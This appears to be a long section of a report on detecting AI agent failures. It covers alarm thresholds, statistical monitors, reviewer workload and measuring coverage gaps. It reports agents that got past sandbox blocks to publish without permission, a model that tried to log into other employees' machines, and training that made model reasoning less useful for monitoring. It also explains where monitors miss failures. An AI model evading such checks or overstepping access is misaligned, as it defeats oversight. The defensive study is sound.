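A firm is justified in keeping some details secret, at least for a while, because publishing the exact commands would help attackers if the flaw is still unfixed. It can send the commands privately to the software's developer and to other AI companies, and immediately publish a question that others can check against their own records. Asking whether sealed test environments can reach the internet would help an attacker very little, and Anthropic needed only that question to find its first three incidents.

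## Setting alarm thresholds and handling alerts

A team searching old records can review the results at its own pace, but when the same query runs on live data, someone has to respond to each alarm before the harm occurs, usually alongside other work. The team therefore needs a threshold that catches most failures without producing more alarms than its staff can handle.

### Why most alarms are false

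A detector's precision follows from its recall, its false-alarm rate and the base rate of the failure. Call these r, f and b. Out of all runs, a share b × r are failures that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless runs that it flags. So

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to software that looks for break-ins. Its example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about two thirds of the records it flagged would come from intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only 2% would.

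AI agent failures can be about as rare. In its first search, Anthropic found six failures in 141,006 runs. The table shows how signatures with different invented rates would perform, on average, on those runs.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Real failures flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.1% | 5.7 | 141 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 6 | 141 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 5.7 | 14 | 29% |
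| 95% | 0.004% | 5.7 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.004% | 3 | 5.6 | 35% |

The first signature produces about 25 false alarms for every real one. For half its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.004%, or one false alarm per 25,000 harmless runs. Perfect recall would hardly improve the ratio, which is why Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example required. Those results are more than 25 years old, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

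The absence of an alarm can seem more informative than it is. With the first signature, 99.9998% of unflagged runs would be harmless, but 99.996% of all runs were harmless anyway. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore score almost as well.

A team can also improve precision by checking only the runs where the failure could happen, which raises the base rate. If those were the 350 runs assumed in the previous section, and they included all six failures, the first signature would flag 5.7 failures and about 0.3 harmless runs, a precision of 94%. Anthropic could not have narrowed its search this way in July because it did not know which environments had an internet connection. A simple network test before each run would identify them.

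### Many signatures at once

Each signature added to a library adds its own false alarms. Suppose an organisation runs 200 signatures, each of which flags only 0.001% of harmless runs. If their errors are independent, about 0.2% of harmless runs will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰). Out of 141,000 harmless runs, that is about 282, compared with one or two for a single signature.

In practice the errors will be correlated, because several signatures may respond to the same event, such as a connection to a public address. Together, the 200 signatures would flag between 0.001% of harmless runs, if they all flagged the same ones, and 0.2%, if no two flagged the same run. Independent errors would already give almost 0.2%, so correlation can greatly reduce the number of flagged runs but barely increase it. The total number of alarms stays at about 282 regardless of correlation, so the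 software should group alarms by run to keep staff from reviewing the same run repeatedly.

Correlated errors also arrive in bursts. After a change to the log format, 150 signatures might raise alarms on the same afternoon, and the person on duty would need to see that the alarms have one cause.

Correlation also affects how strongly a double match indicates a failure. If errors were independent, two or more of the 200 signatures would flag the same harmless run only about once in 500,000 runs, so a double match would be strong evidence of a failure. But if both signatures respond to the same connection, the second match adds almost no further evidence.

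One remedy is to set a limit on false alarms for the whole library and divide it among the signatures. If 200 signatures shared a false-alarm limit of 0.004% equally, each could flag only one harmless run in five million, which few could achieve. More realistically, the team could give most of the allowance to signatures for severe failures and switch on the others only for systems that meet the conditions for the original failure.

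### Setting a threshold from a few failures

Many detectors, including models that review runs, can score each run, and the team has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. With hundreds of past failures, the team could measure recall at each possible threshold. Most libraries have only a few comparable cases, but conformal prediction, a statistical method, can still give a limited guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to set thresholds for warning systems in cars and robots.

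In the simplest method, the team scores its n past failures and raises an alarm for any run that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. When a new failure of the same kind occurs, there are n + 1 failures, and each is equally likely to have the lowest score. The detector misses the new failure only if it scores lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 past failures the limit is 5%, and with four it is 20%.

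The method does not limit false alarms. Suppose four past failures score 0.92, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.35, and the threshold is the lowest score, 0.35. If 12% of harmless runs score that high, the detector will flag about 17,000 of the 141,000. The team could ignore the lowest case and raise the threshold to 0.81, which might cut the false alarms to 300. But the detector would then miss a new failure whose score was the lowest or second-lowest of the five, so the limit on the chance of a miss would rise to 40%. A better detector that scored the fourth failure higher would avoid this choice.

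Luo and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a low miss rate from few cases means accepting many false alarms. For a broad class of methods that use only the order of the scores, guaranteeing a miss rate of ε with n cases requires a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With four cases and a 5% target, that is 75%. A team could meet this target by raising an alarm at random three quarters of the time, whatever the score, and using the threshold otherwise. The threshold alone has a 20% chance of a miss, so the overall chance would be a quarter of that, or 5%, but the system would raise too many false alarms to be useful. In their experiments, about 30 unsafe examples were enough to meet a 5% target with few false alarms, though the main test used driving data, where software can predict fairly well whether two cars will come too close.

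The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 failures that a team might have collected. An unlucky team, whose 19 cases all happened to be easy to detect, would set its threshold too high. About one team in seven would set a threshold that misses more than 10% of new failures. A team would need 59 past failures to be 95% confident that its threshold misses no more than 5% of new ones.

All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old failures and the new one could have occurred in any order with equal probability. That assumption can easily fail:

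- The past cases may be near-copies. Four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of one exercise, so they are closer to three cases than to six.
- A new model may fail in ways that produce lower scores than the old model's failures did.
- An engineer may have built the detector from the same failures that set the threshold. They will tend to score higher than new ones, so the team should keep separate cases for each purpose.
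- The library contains only failures that somebody noticed, and those may be easier to detect than the rest.

Misses can also come in groups. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter a great deal to a company with a large fleet. An organisation that runs thousands of copies of one agent is in a similar position to the fleet company, because a detector that misses a failure in one copy may miss the same failure in all the others.

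### Checking the same run repeatedly

A threshold that works for a single check may be far too sensitive when the software checks every step of a run. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless 200-step runs.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how repeated testing can cause false alarms in a related task, detecting whether a language model that grades another system's answers has itself changed. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate, repeated after each new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, did so in about 3%.

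Many sequential tests work like a series of fair bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and at each step bets that the run is failing. If the run is harmless, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how often anyone looks. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

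Suppose the sandbox blocks a connection in 10% of the steps of harmless runs and 40% of the steps of failing ones. Each step with a block multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If a run has blocks in its first, second and fourth steps but not its third, the stake after each step is 4, 16, 10.7 and 43, so the alarm goes off at the fourth step.

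These multipliers are fair only if a harmless agent has a 10% chance of being blocked at each step, whatever happened before. A harmless agent that keeps retrying a broken connection may be blocked three times in a row, which would raise the stake to 64, and the false-alarm guarantee would no longer hold.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a sequential test to monitor software that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. All 135 runs on uncontaminated data produced an alarm, when only about seven should have if the test's assumptions had held. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the same test raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. Han and Qu did not test language models, and successive readings in their data were unusually strongly linked. But the steps of an agent's run also depend on one another, so a team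 should run any sequential test on a large set of its own harmless runs and count the alarms before trusting its false-alarm guarantee.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by setting the threshold from whole runs. The method calculates the evidence of failure at each step, records the highest value in each successful run, and sets a threshold that few of these values exceed. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, as long as the successful runs are independent of one another and similar to future ones. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the alternatives tested. A failure in this study meant a wrong final result, which is much more common than an attack on an outsider.

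A simpler method may be good enough. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm the first time a model's safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which is also set from past examples. On mathematics problems, it detected incorrect solutions about halfway through, earlier than E-valuator did, although E-valuator caught more of the failures in some tests.

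The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. With a target false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of the incorrect solutions, while those that used only the first model's confidence in its own words caught about half. A team with limited time should probably improve the score before adopting a more complicated test.

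In the comparison of scores, Schirmer and colleagues used target false-alarm rates between 5% and 50%. Even a 5% rate would flag about 7,000 harmless runs out of 141,000. Sadhuka and colleagues' method would need about 75,000 successful runs to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.004% with 95% confidence. A large AI company may have that many, but most organisations will need other ways to reduce how many alarms reach their staff.

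The supplier of the reviewing model may change it without notice, so if the number of alarms doubles overnight, the agents may have become worse or the reviewing model stricter. To distinguish such causes, Li also had the grading model regularly rescore items from a fixed set of 200 that people had already labelled. A change in those scores can only come from the grading model. The method detected a real version change in 60 of 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, after a median of about 500 and 560 items respectively. An incident-matching team could do the same with a fixed set of reviewed runs.

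### The cost of a miss and the cost of an alarm

An alarm is worth investigating if its precision, multiplied by the harm a prompt response would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating it. If a review costs $200 and stopping a failure prevents $100,000 of harm (both figures are invented), the break-even precision is 0.2%. The signature with 4% precision is then well worth running, because its 147 alarms cost about $29,000 to review and could prevent $570,000 of harm.

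An even lower threshold might not be worthwhile, however. Suppose the team could raise recall from 95% to 98% by accepting a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would catch an extra 0.18 failures on average and review about 1,270 more harmless runs, at a cost of $254,000. That is about $1.4 million for each additional failure caught, far more than the harm prevented. The team should make this comparison for each change in the threshold, since the average cost per failure can look acceptable even when the latest change costs more than it saves.

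*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting can work when answer quality is declining slowly, but it is dangerous when the next step may be a payment or an upload.

Staged review is usually a better compromise. A language model reads the runs that the signature flags, and people see only those the model also flags. The table below uses invented figures. A strict reviewing model forwards 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms it receives, and a lenient one forwards 98% and 20%. Each run the model reads costs $0.30, and the other costs are the same as before.

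| Arrangement | Overall recall | Alerts for people | Precision | Cost of review | Total cost, including misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature only | 95% | 147 | 4% | $29,300 | $59,300 |
| Strict reviewing model | 86% | 12 | 42% | $2,500 | $89,500 |
| Lenient reviewing model | 93% | 34 | 17% | $6,800 | $48,200 |

The strict model gives people the least work and has the best precision, but its total cost is the highest because it discards more real failures. The lenient model's total cost is the lowest. If a miss cost only $5,000, the strict model would be the cheapest, at about $6,800, compared with $8,900 for the lenient one. A team can't choose between them without at least a rough estimate of the harm a miss causes.

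The table probably overstates how well the second stage works. The runs it receives have already matched the failure signature, so a reviewing model that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless runs may wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless runs it receives here.

Li tested a different form of staging, in which a cheap model grades every answer and an expensive one grades a sample. One version increases the sample as evidence of a problem builds up. The two-stage monitors detected a decline in quality confined to one topic at 21–43% of the cost of grading everything with the expensive model, though the cheapest versions took longer. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the mild form of this decline at any of the three sampling rates tested. This approach is better suited to detecting gradual declines than single dangerous actions, which a sample may not include.

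An organisation may also have several monitors with different costs. Banerjee and Raju describe work by Hua and colleagues on combining such monitors to detect as many harmful outputs as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget.

### How people respond to false alarms

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who sees a real failure will recognise it, which Axelsson doubted. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. By that standard, only one of the signatures in the first table comes close to acceptable.

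More recent evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts sort alarms all day. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) connect poor alarms with analyst burnout and argue that clearer, more meaningful alarms would reduce it and improve analysts' decisions. Their study is qualitative and based on analysts' views, so it is better evidence of how analysts experience false alarms than of how common they are, despite the figure in the title.

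In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated a real problem and why. The employees were correct in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

The sample is small and the accuracy may differ elsewhere, but the result suggests that human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly dismissed 17% of real failures, a signature's 95% recall would fall to 79% after review. The lack of correct justifications is also a problem because an incident-matching team needs to know why a run was harmless before it can use that run to improve a signature.

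Workload makes both problems worse. At half an hour each, the 147 alarms in the earlier example would take one person almost two working weeks. If that person reviewed them in order of arrival, a real failure near the end of the queue would cause harm long before anyone looked at it. A team should first review the alarms with the most serious possible harm and the least time left to act. Before choosing the threshold, it should also estimate how many alarms its staff can review. If it expects more alarms than that, it should reduce the number by staging or by narrowing the signatures.

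### What an alert should show

A score of 0.87 gives a reviewer nothing to check. An alert can instead show what matched, what happened last time and how the current run differs. For the signature drawn from the public-repository case, a useful alert might read:

> A coding agent may be about to publish something without permission. At 10:42 UTC the sandbox blocked its connection to a public site. At 10:51 it reached the same site through another tool and began to open an account. The site is not on the task's permitted list, and the log contains no approval from the user. In the earlier case, the agent published its result about an hour after it first tried to get past the restrictions. Four of the last 40 alerts from this signature were real. The agent is still running, and the system will pause it if nobody responds by 11:05.

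The reviewer can check each of these facts in the log. The alert includes the count of four in 40 because people tend to give an alarm too much weight when a failure is rare and too little after a long series of false alarms. The alert should also link to the nearest harmless look-alike and list any missing records. For instance, the reviewer needs to know if the list of permitted destinations is a month old.

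### Who may pause a system, and when

Most false alarms waste far more of the reviewers' time than the agents' time. Pausing every run flagged by the signature with 4% precision would interrupt only 0.1% of harmless runs. For severe failures, it therefore makes sense to pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether it should continue. This removes most of the time pressure on the reviewer, as long as the agent can stop safely. An agent halfway through moving customer records should finish or reverse that step before it pauses.

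Pausing an entire service is a big decision, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible responses to an alarm, including recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback, running an audit, bringing in human review and suspending a single feature. For example, a shop whose chatbot has made a doubtful promise could stop it from deciding refunds but let it keep answering questions about delivery.

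An automatic response should do little harm when the alarm is false. In Han and Qu's experiment, each alarm made the forecasting software adapt faster and partly reset it. During one difficult period in the weather data, repeated false alarms triggered this response so often that one model's error was about 12 times as large as without the monitor. They conclude that existing methods lack a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is false. Pausing one agent usually meets this condition, but retraining a model or deleting an account may not.

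The person on duty should have the authority to pause a run without asking the team that owns it, because that team has a reason to keep it going and may be asleep. Restarting the run should require a second person who has seen the evidence. If this rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's responders could have stopped the run first and discussed it afterwards, much as Anthropic did with its evaluations in July. Both cases involved tests, which are less disruptive to stop than a service with paying customers.

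The deadline for reviewing an alert should come from the lead time in the case record. If an agent usually takes 60 minutes to get from a registry's sign-up page to an upload, and stopping it takes 10, a reviewer has at most 50 minutes. Because some agents will be faster, 20 or 30 minutes would be safer. A single deadline for all alerts, such as OpenAI's target of 30 minutes for notifying staff, is easier to remember but can be too long for some failures and needlessly short for others. If nobody answers by the deadline, the run should pause for severe failures, but for minor ones it can continue while the alert goes to somebody else.

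### Recording the verdict

Reviewers should give every alert one of four verdicts: real failure, near miss, harmless or "cannot tell". Without "cannot tell", they will tend to label unclear runs as harmless, which will make the signature's precision look lower than it is.

A reviewer should cite a particular record to support the verdict, such as the user's message approving a post, instead of writing a general explanation. Results from Moosmann and colleagues suggest that explanations are often wrong even when the decision is right. The second reviewer who checks a sample of the dismissed alerts should not see the first verdict.

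The record should also include when the alarm went off, when somebody first read it and when the run stopped. If staff typically take 40 minutes to read alarms for one signature, and the harm occurs 30 minutes after the alarm, lowering the threshold will help only if it triggers the alarm earlier. Otherwise, the team needs to respond faster or have the run pause automatically.

Verdicts gradually improve the threshold as well. If the team has four examples of a kind of failure and confirms six more, the conformal limit on misses falls from 20% to 9%. But the six must include any failures that the detector missed and somebody found by other means. If the team adds only failures that triggered an alarm, the lowest score in the library cannot fall below the current threshold, and the 9% limit will be too low.

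## Measuring what the library misses

Reviewers' verdicts show how often a signature's alarms are right, but they provide little information about failures that never trigger an alarm. The library can miss a failure in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Gap | Example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has never happened before | An agent does harm in a way that has no precedent | Estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new type |
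| Nobody reported it | A chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, and the customer never finds out | Compare the library with an independent count |
| The record lacks usable detail | A news story describes the harm but not what led to it | Try to write signatures from a random sample of records |
| Nobody logged the activity | A setting turns off the log for one group of users | Send a known failure through every route and look for the record |

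The first two gaps look the same from inside an organisation. If the library has no case of an agent bribing a contractor, either no agent has done it or nobody has reported it.

### Kinds of failure that are not in the library

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a type not yet seen. Biologists can use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. For a case library, the estimate is the number of failure types that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of cases.

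Suppose a library has 200 cases, and 60 of them are the only case of their type. The chance that the next case will be of a new type is then about 60/200, or 30%. To see why, imagine removing one case at random. Its type disappears from the library only if it was one of those 60. If the cases arrived in random order, the last one therefore had a 30% chance of being of a new type, and the next one should have nearly the same chance.

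*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the average squared error of this estimate at no more than about 0.62/n, where n is the number of cases. With 200 cases, the limit is 0.0031. Its square root is 0.056, so the 30% estimate would typically be off by no more than about six percentage points. A library four times as large would halve the error.

The choice of categories can matter far more. The table sorts the same 200 cases in three ways (the counts are invented).

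| Categories | Example of a type | Types that appear once | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | Agent misuses a tool | 10 | 5% |
| Medium | Agent posts to a forbidden site after a block | 60 | 30% |
| Fine | Agent posts benchmark results to a forbidden code repository after a block | 120 | 60% |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted the data into 14 activities, then split these by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 44 and finally 78 states. Each split raised the share of the data in states with too few examples. With even finer states, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples. These figures leave out any state that had never appeared.

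The right categories depend on what the estimate is for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a developer could count a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. For incident matching, a failure could count as new if no existing signature would flag it. A team can test this by setting aside each case in turn and running the signatures drawn from the other 199 on that case's telemetry. The share of cases that no signature flags is more useful than an estimate based on database labels.

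Biased reporting can move the estimate in either direction. If the press publishes 100 more stories about one familiar type of scam, the estimate falls from 30% to 20% (60/300), although the organisation's own systems are no safer. If journalists lose interest in repeats and cover only half of the 140, the estimate rises to 46% (60/130), as long as each of those types still appears at least twice. Duplicates also lower it. If the library holds two copies of 15 of the one-off cases, those types no longer look like one-offs, and the estimate falls to 21% (45/215).

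Li and colleagues can correct for a sample that differs from real use, but only if they know how much more or less likely each task was to enter the sample. Nobody knows this for news reports. An estimate from a public database therefore applies to the next case added to that database, which may be very different from the next failure in a particular company.

A company can get a more relevant estimate from a random sample of its own runs. Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions. They used a language model to identify the failures and sorted them into 538 categories. At first, when every category was unseen, the next session had about a 15% chance of containing a new kind of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions, on average, to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. These percentages are shares of all sessions, but the 30% in the library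 example is a share of failures. If 0.5% of runs fail and 30% of those failures are of a new type, only 0.15% of runs will contain a new type of failure.

Developers usually check such a number repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. Li and colleagues avoid this with fair bets like those in the sequential tests described earlier. For example, to rule out a 10% chance of a new kind of failure, the stake could start at 1, grow by 10% after each session without a new kind, and fall to a tenth of its value after each session with one. After 32 sessions in a row without a new kind, the stake would be about 21, enough for 95% confidence. Their full method combines many bet sizes and starting points, so a burst of new failures early in testing weakens the result less.

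None of these estimates takes severity into account. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000, however much harm it would do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot limit the expected harm from such events.

### Failures that nobody reported

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. These reports gave Abraham, Chen and colleagues a rare chance to compare the AI Incident Database with a mandatory record in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring and used fixed rules to assign each month to one of six, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They did this once with the database's incidents and once with the state's collision reports,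 and the two phases matched in 15.3% of months.

Some matches would occur by luck. If one source puts half of all months in a phase and the other puts 20% there, they will both choose that phase in about 10% of months even if they are unrelated. Adding up these products for all six phases gives the agreement expected by chance, which here was 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

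κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa this close to 0 means hardly more agreement than chance, so the database was almost no help in identifying the phase in the state's records. The paper bases this on 85 months but dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so one of those details must be wrong.

Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 months in which the database had no incidents. None of these could match, because California recorded at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. Late reporting was not the main cause, since shifting the data by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation.

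The two sources also differ in coverage, since California counts minor collisions that newspapers would not report, while the database included some incidents from other states and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision. The study is strong evidence against CORTEX's practice of treating counts in the database as failure rates. It is weaker evidence about matching, because a library may need only one good record of each kind of failure, and the researchers did not check which kinds were missing.

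They then asked what a knowledgeable reader could learn from the database without the state's figures. They set aside the Tesla incidents, read the reports on the rest, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a crash in June 2022 that showed its rival Cruise had begun operating there, and the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to withdraw. They say this sequence picks out two of the most important shifts in the state's data. The dates match only roughly, since the closest shifts their software found in that data were in December 2021 and August 2023.

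The readers added knowledge of who was operating and where, which incident counts do not include. But the readers were the researchers themselves, who already had the state's data, and they did not test an independent panel. The turning points also mark changes in how much the cars were driven rather than how safe they were.

An organisation can estimate how many failures it misses by comparing two sources that find failures independently. Suppose customer complaints reveal 50 failures in a year, and a review of transcripts finds 40, of which 10 were also in the complaints. The complaints included a quarter of the failures the review found. If they included a quarter of all failures, there were about 200 in total, and the two sources together missed 120. The real number is probably higher, because obvious failures are more likely than subtle ones to appear in both sources.

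### Records without enough detail

To measure this gap, an engineer can draw 50 records at random and try to write a signature from each. Suppose 32 describe no sign before the harm, and another six describe a sign that the organisation's telemetry doesn't capture. That leaves 12 usable records, or 24%. Somebody has to get more detail from the source for the 32, and the organisation could start recording the missing signals for the six.

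A developer may also withhold the details of an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic completely redacted one incident from a risk report it published on 14 August 2026. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Other developers know that the incident happened but have no way to look for similar failures in their own systems.

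### Activity that nobody logged

The same risk report disclosed a serious logging gap. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, gives the same figures.

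The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. A drop in flags can alert a team to a broken log, but this traffic had produced no flags from the start, so there was no drop to notice. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not cover the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from contractors who were deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 from other contractors. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

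That is reassuring about the 62. For the 378, a sample of 30 could easily contain no concerning transcripts even if about one in 12 of the 378 were concerning. Staff could have reduced this uncertainty by reading more of them, and could have tested the model's search by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

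A simple test could have revealed the gap in the first week. Someone tries every route by which people or software can reach the model, including contractors' tools, and sends a prompt that the classifier should block. They then check that each prompt was blocked and that a record of it arrived. As in a search of old records, the list of routes should come from a source other than the logs, such as access permissions or billing. The team should repeat the test whenever someone changes a setting that exempts traffic from a safeguard.

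An organisation can combine these measurements into a rough figure for coverage. Suppose 70% of next year's failures are of a kind already in the library, 60% of those kinds have at least one usable record, and the telemetry captures 90% of activity. If these proportions are independent, coverage is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38%. Signatures with a recall of 80% would then catch about 30% of all failures. Raising recall to 90% would add about four percentage points, while getting usable records for 80% of the known kinds would add about ten.

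### Testing the library on later cases

A better check on a working tool is to build it only from cases before a certain date and test it on later ones. Suppose the library of 200 had 150 cases at the start of the year, and 45 of them were the only case of their type. The Good–Turing estimate was then 30%, so about 15 of the next 50 cases should have been of new types. If 12 were, chance could easily explain the difference. If 30 were, that would be strong evidence that the team's systems, or the way people report failures, had changed.

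The team then runs the old signatures on the later cases. They might flag 19 of the 38 familiar failures and one of the 12 unfamiliar ones. The overall recall of 40% combines two different problems, since the signatures miss half the failures they were written for and almost all the others. The team should also test the signatures on harmless runs from the later period, because a signature that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

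Information from after the cut-off can easily leak into such a test. Each case should count from the day it entered the library, not the day it happened, because nobody could have used it earlier. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, happened in January but came to light only in August. The team also has to remove later edits to old records. A language model that helps to write signatures or review runs may have been trained on accounts of the later failures, so the team should use one whose training data end before the cut-off. RiskLens's test on later products had a similar design but scored how relevant its matches were, not whether the products went on to fail.

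Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, apply this idea to new models. They take recent conversations with the current model, have the new model write the next reply to each, and look for kinds of misbehaviour they have not seen before. They then finalise their list of categories and estimate how common each will be. After release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic and check whether any important category was missing. The simulation covers a single reply and may not reproduce the state of the model's tools, so it suits chatbots better than agents that work for hours.

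### Planting and replaying failures

Later cases may take months to arrive, but a team can plant known failures at any time. It might have a test agent try to post to a forbidden site that the team controls, and not tell the reviewers on duty. This tests every step from the log to the person who answers the alert. Planting look-alikes, such as an agent that has permission to post, tests whether reviewers can tell them from failures.

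If the team plants 20 failures and catches 16, the measured recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Real failures are also likely to be harder to catch than planted ones, because the people who plant failures know what the library contains. The team can reduce this bias by having someone who has never seen the signatures design the planted failures.

A team can replay a past failure in two ways. It can run the old telemetry through a new detector, which takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but cannot show what the agent would have done after a block. It can also rebuild the environment and run the agent again, which shows how the agent responds to a block, but the agent may behave differently than it did originally. If the failure recurs in six of ten reruns and the detector catches five, its recall is five out of six, because the failure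 did not occur in the other four.

OpenAI took the second approach in the replay described earlier, which it reported in July 2026. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the long-running model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But the replay used few environments, and OpenAI acknowledged that its reconstruction was imperfect. It also published no rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the safeguards went from catching 20% of these actions to 50%, or from 60% to 95%.

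The label "low severity" may also understate the risk. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, logged in to the same user's other machines, and tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. No harm followed, but an early-warning system should treat an attempt to enter other people's machines as a possible precursor, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents show that such attempts can escalate.

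A replay can test only for failures that somebody has already found. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the long-running model's new behaviour, which the company found only because it monitored a limited release. It then built evaluations from those failures, and says that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in real use. This supports keeping a case library, though OpenAI gives no figures. The replay covered the model's internal use, not cybersecurity tests like the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

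### When a model update makes signatures stale

A signature describes how a particular model failed, and that model's successor may fail differently. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so a signature for "repeated blocks, then a message to the user" would have matched them well. The long-running model kept looking for another way out, so it would not have matched. A more capable model may also need fewer attempts and never reach a threshold such as ten blocked connections.

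Signatures that depend on written reasoning can also go stale because of how a model is trained. If training rewards a model partly for what its reasoning looks like, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers the reward. Zvi quotes Anthropic's disclosure that its training process had accidentally exposed reasoning to this kind of reward. This affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. According to Zvi, Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. A team could therefore lose recall after switching models even if its logs, signatures and thresholds stayed the same.

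The team should repeat its planted and replayed failures on every new model before switching to it, and compare the results for each signature. If one signature caught 18 of 20 failures with the old model and 11 of 20 with the new one, the engineer can examine the nine misses and widen the signature or write a second one. The old signature should stay in use as long as any system still runs the old model. Some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so a few of these tests are worth running every week as well.

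### Finding failures without a signature

Anomaly detection can catch a new kind of failure the first time it occurs, but a low anomaly count does not mean good coverage. Pal and colleagues point out that a system can receive very few abnormal-looking inputs and still encounter many valid situations for which it has too few examples.

Random review is slower, but it can find failures that look normal and estimate how many the signatures miss. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds no failures, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs are failures. With 20,000 runs a month, that could still mean almost 200 missed failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews, again with no failures found.

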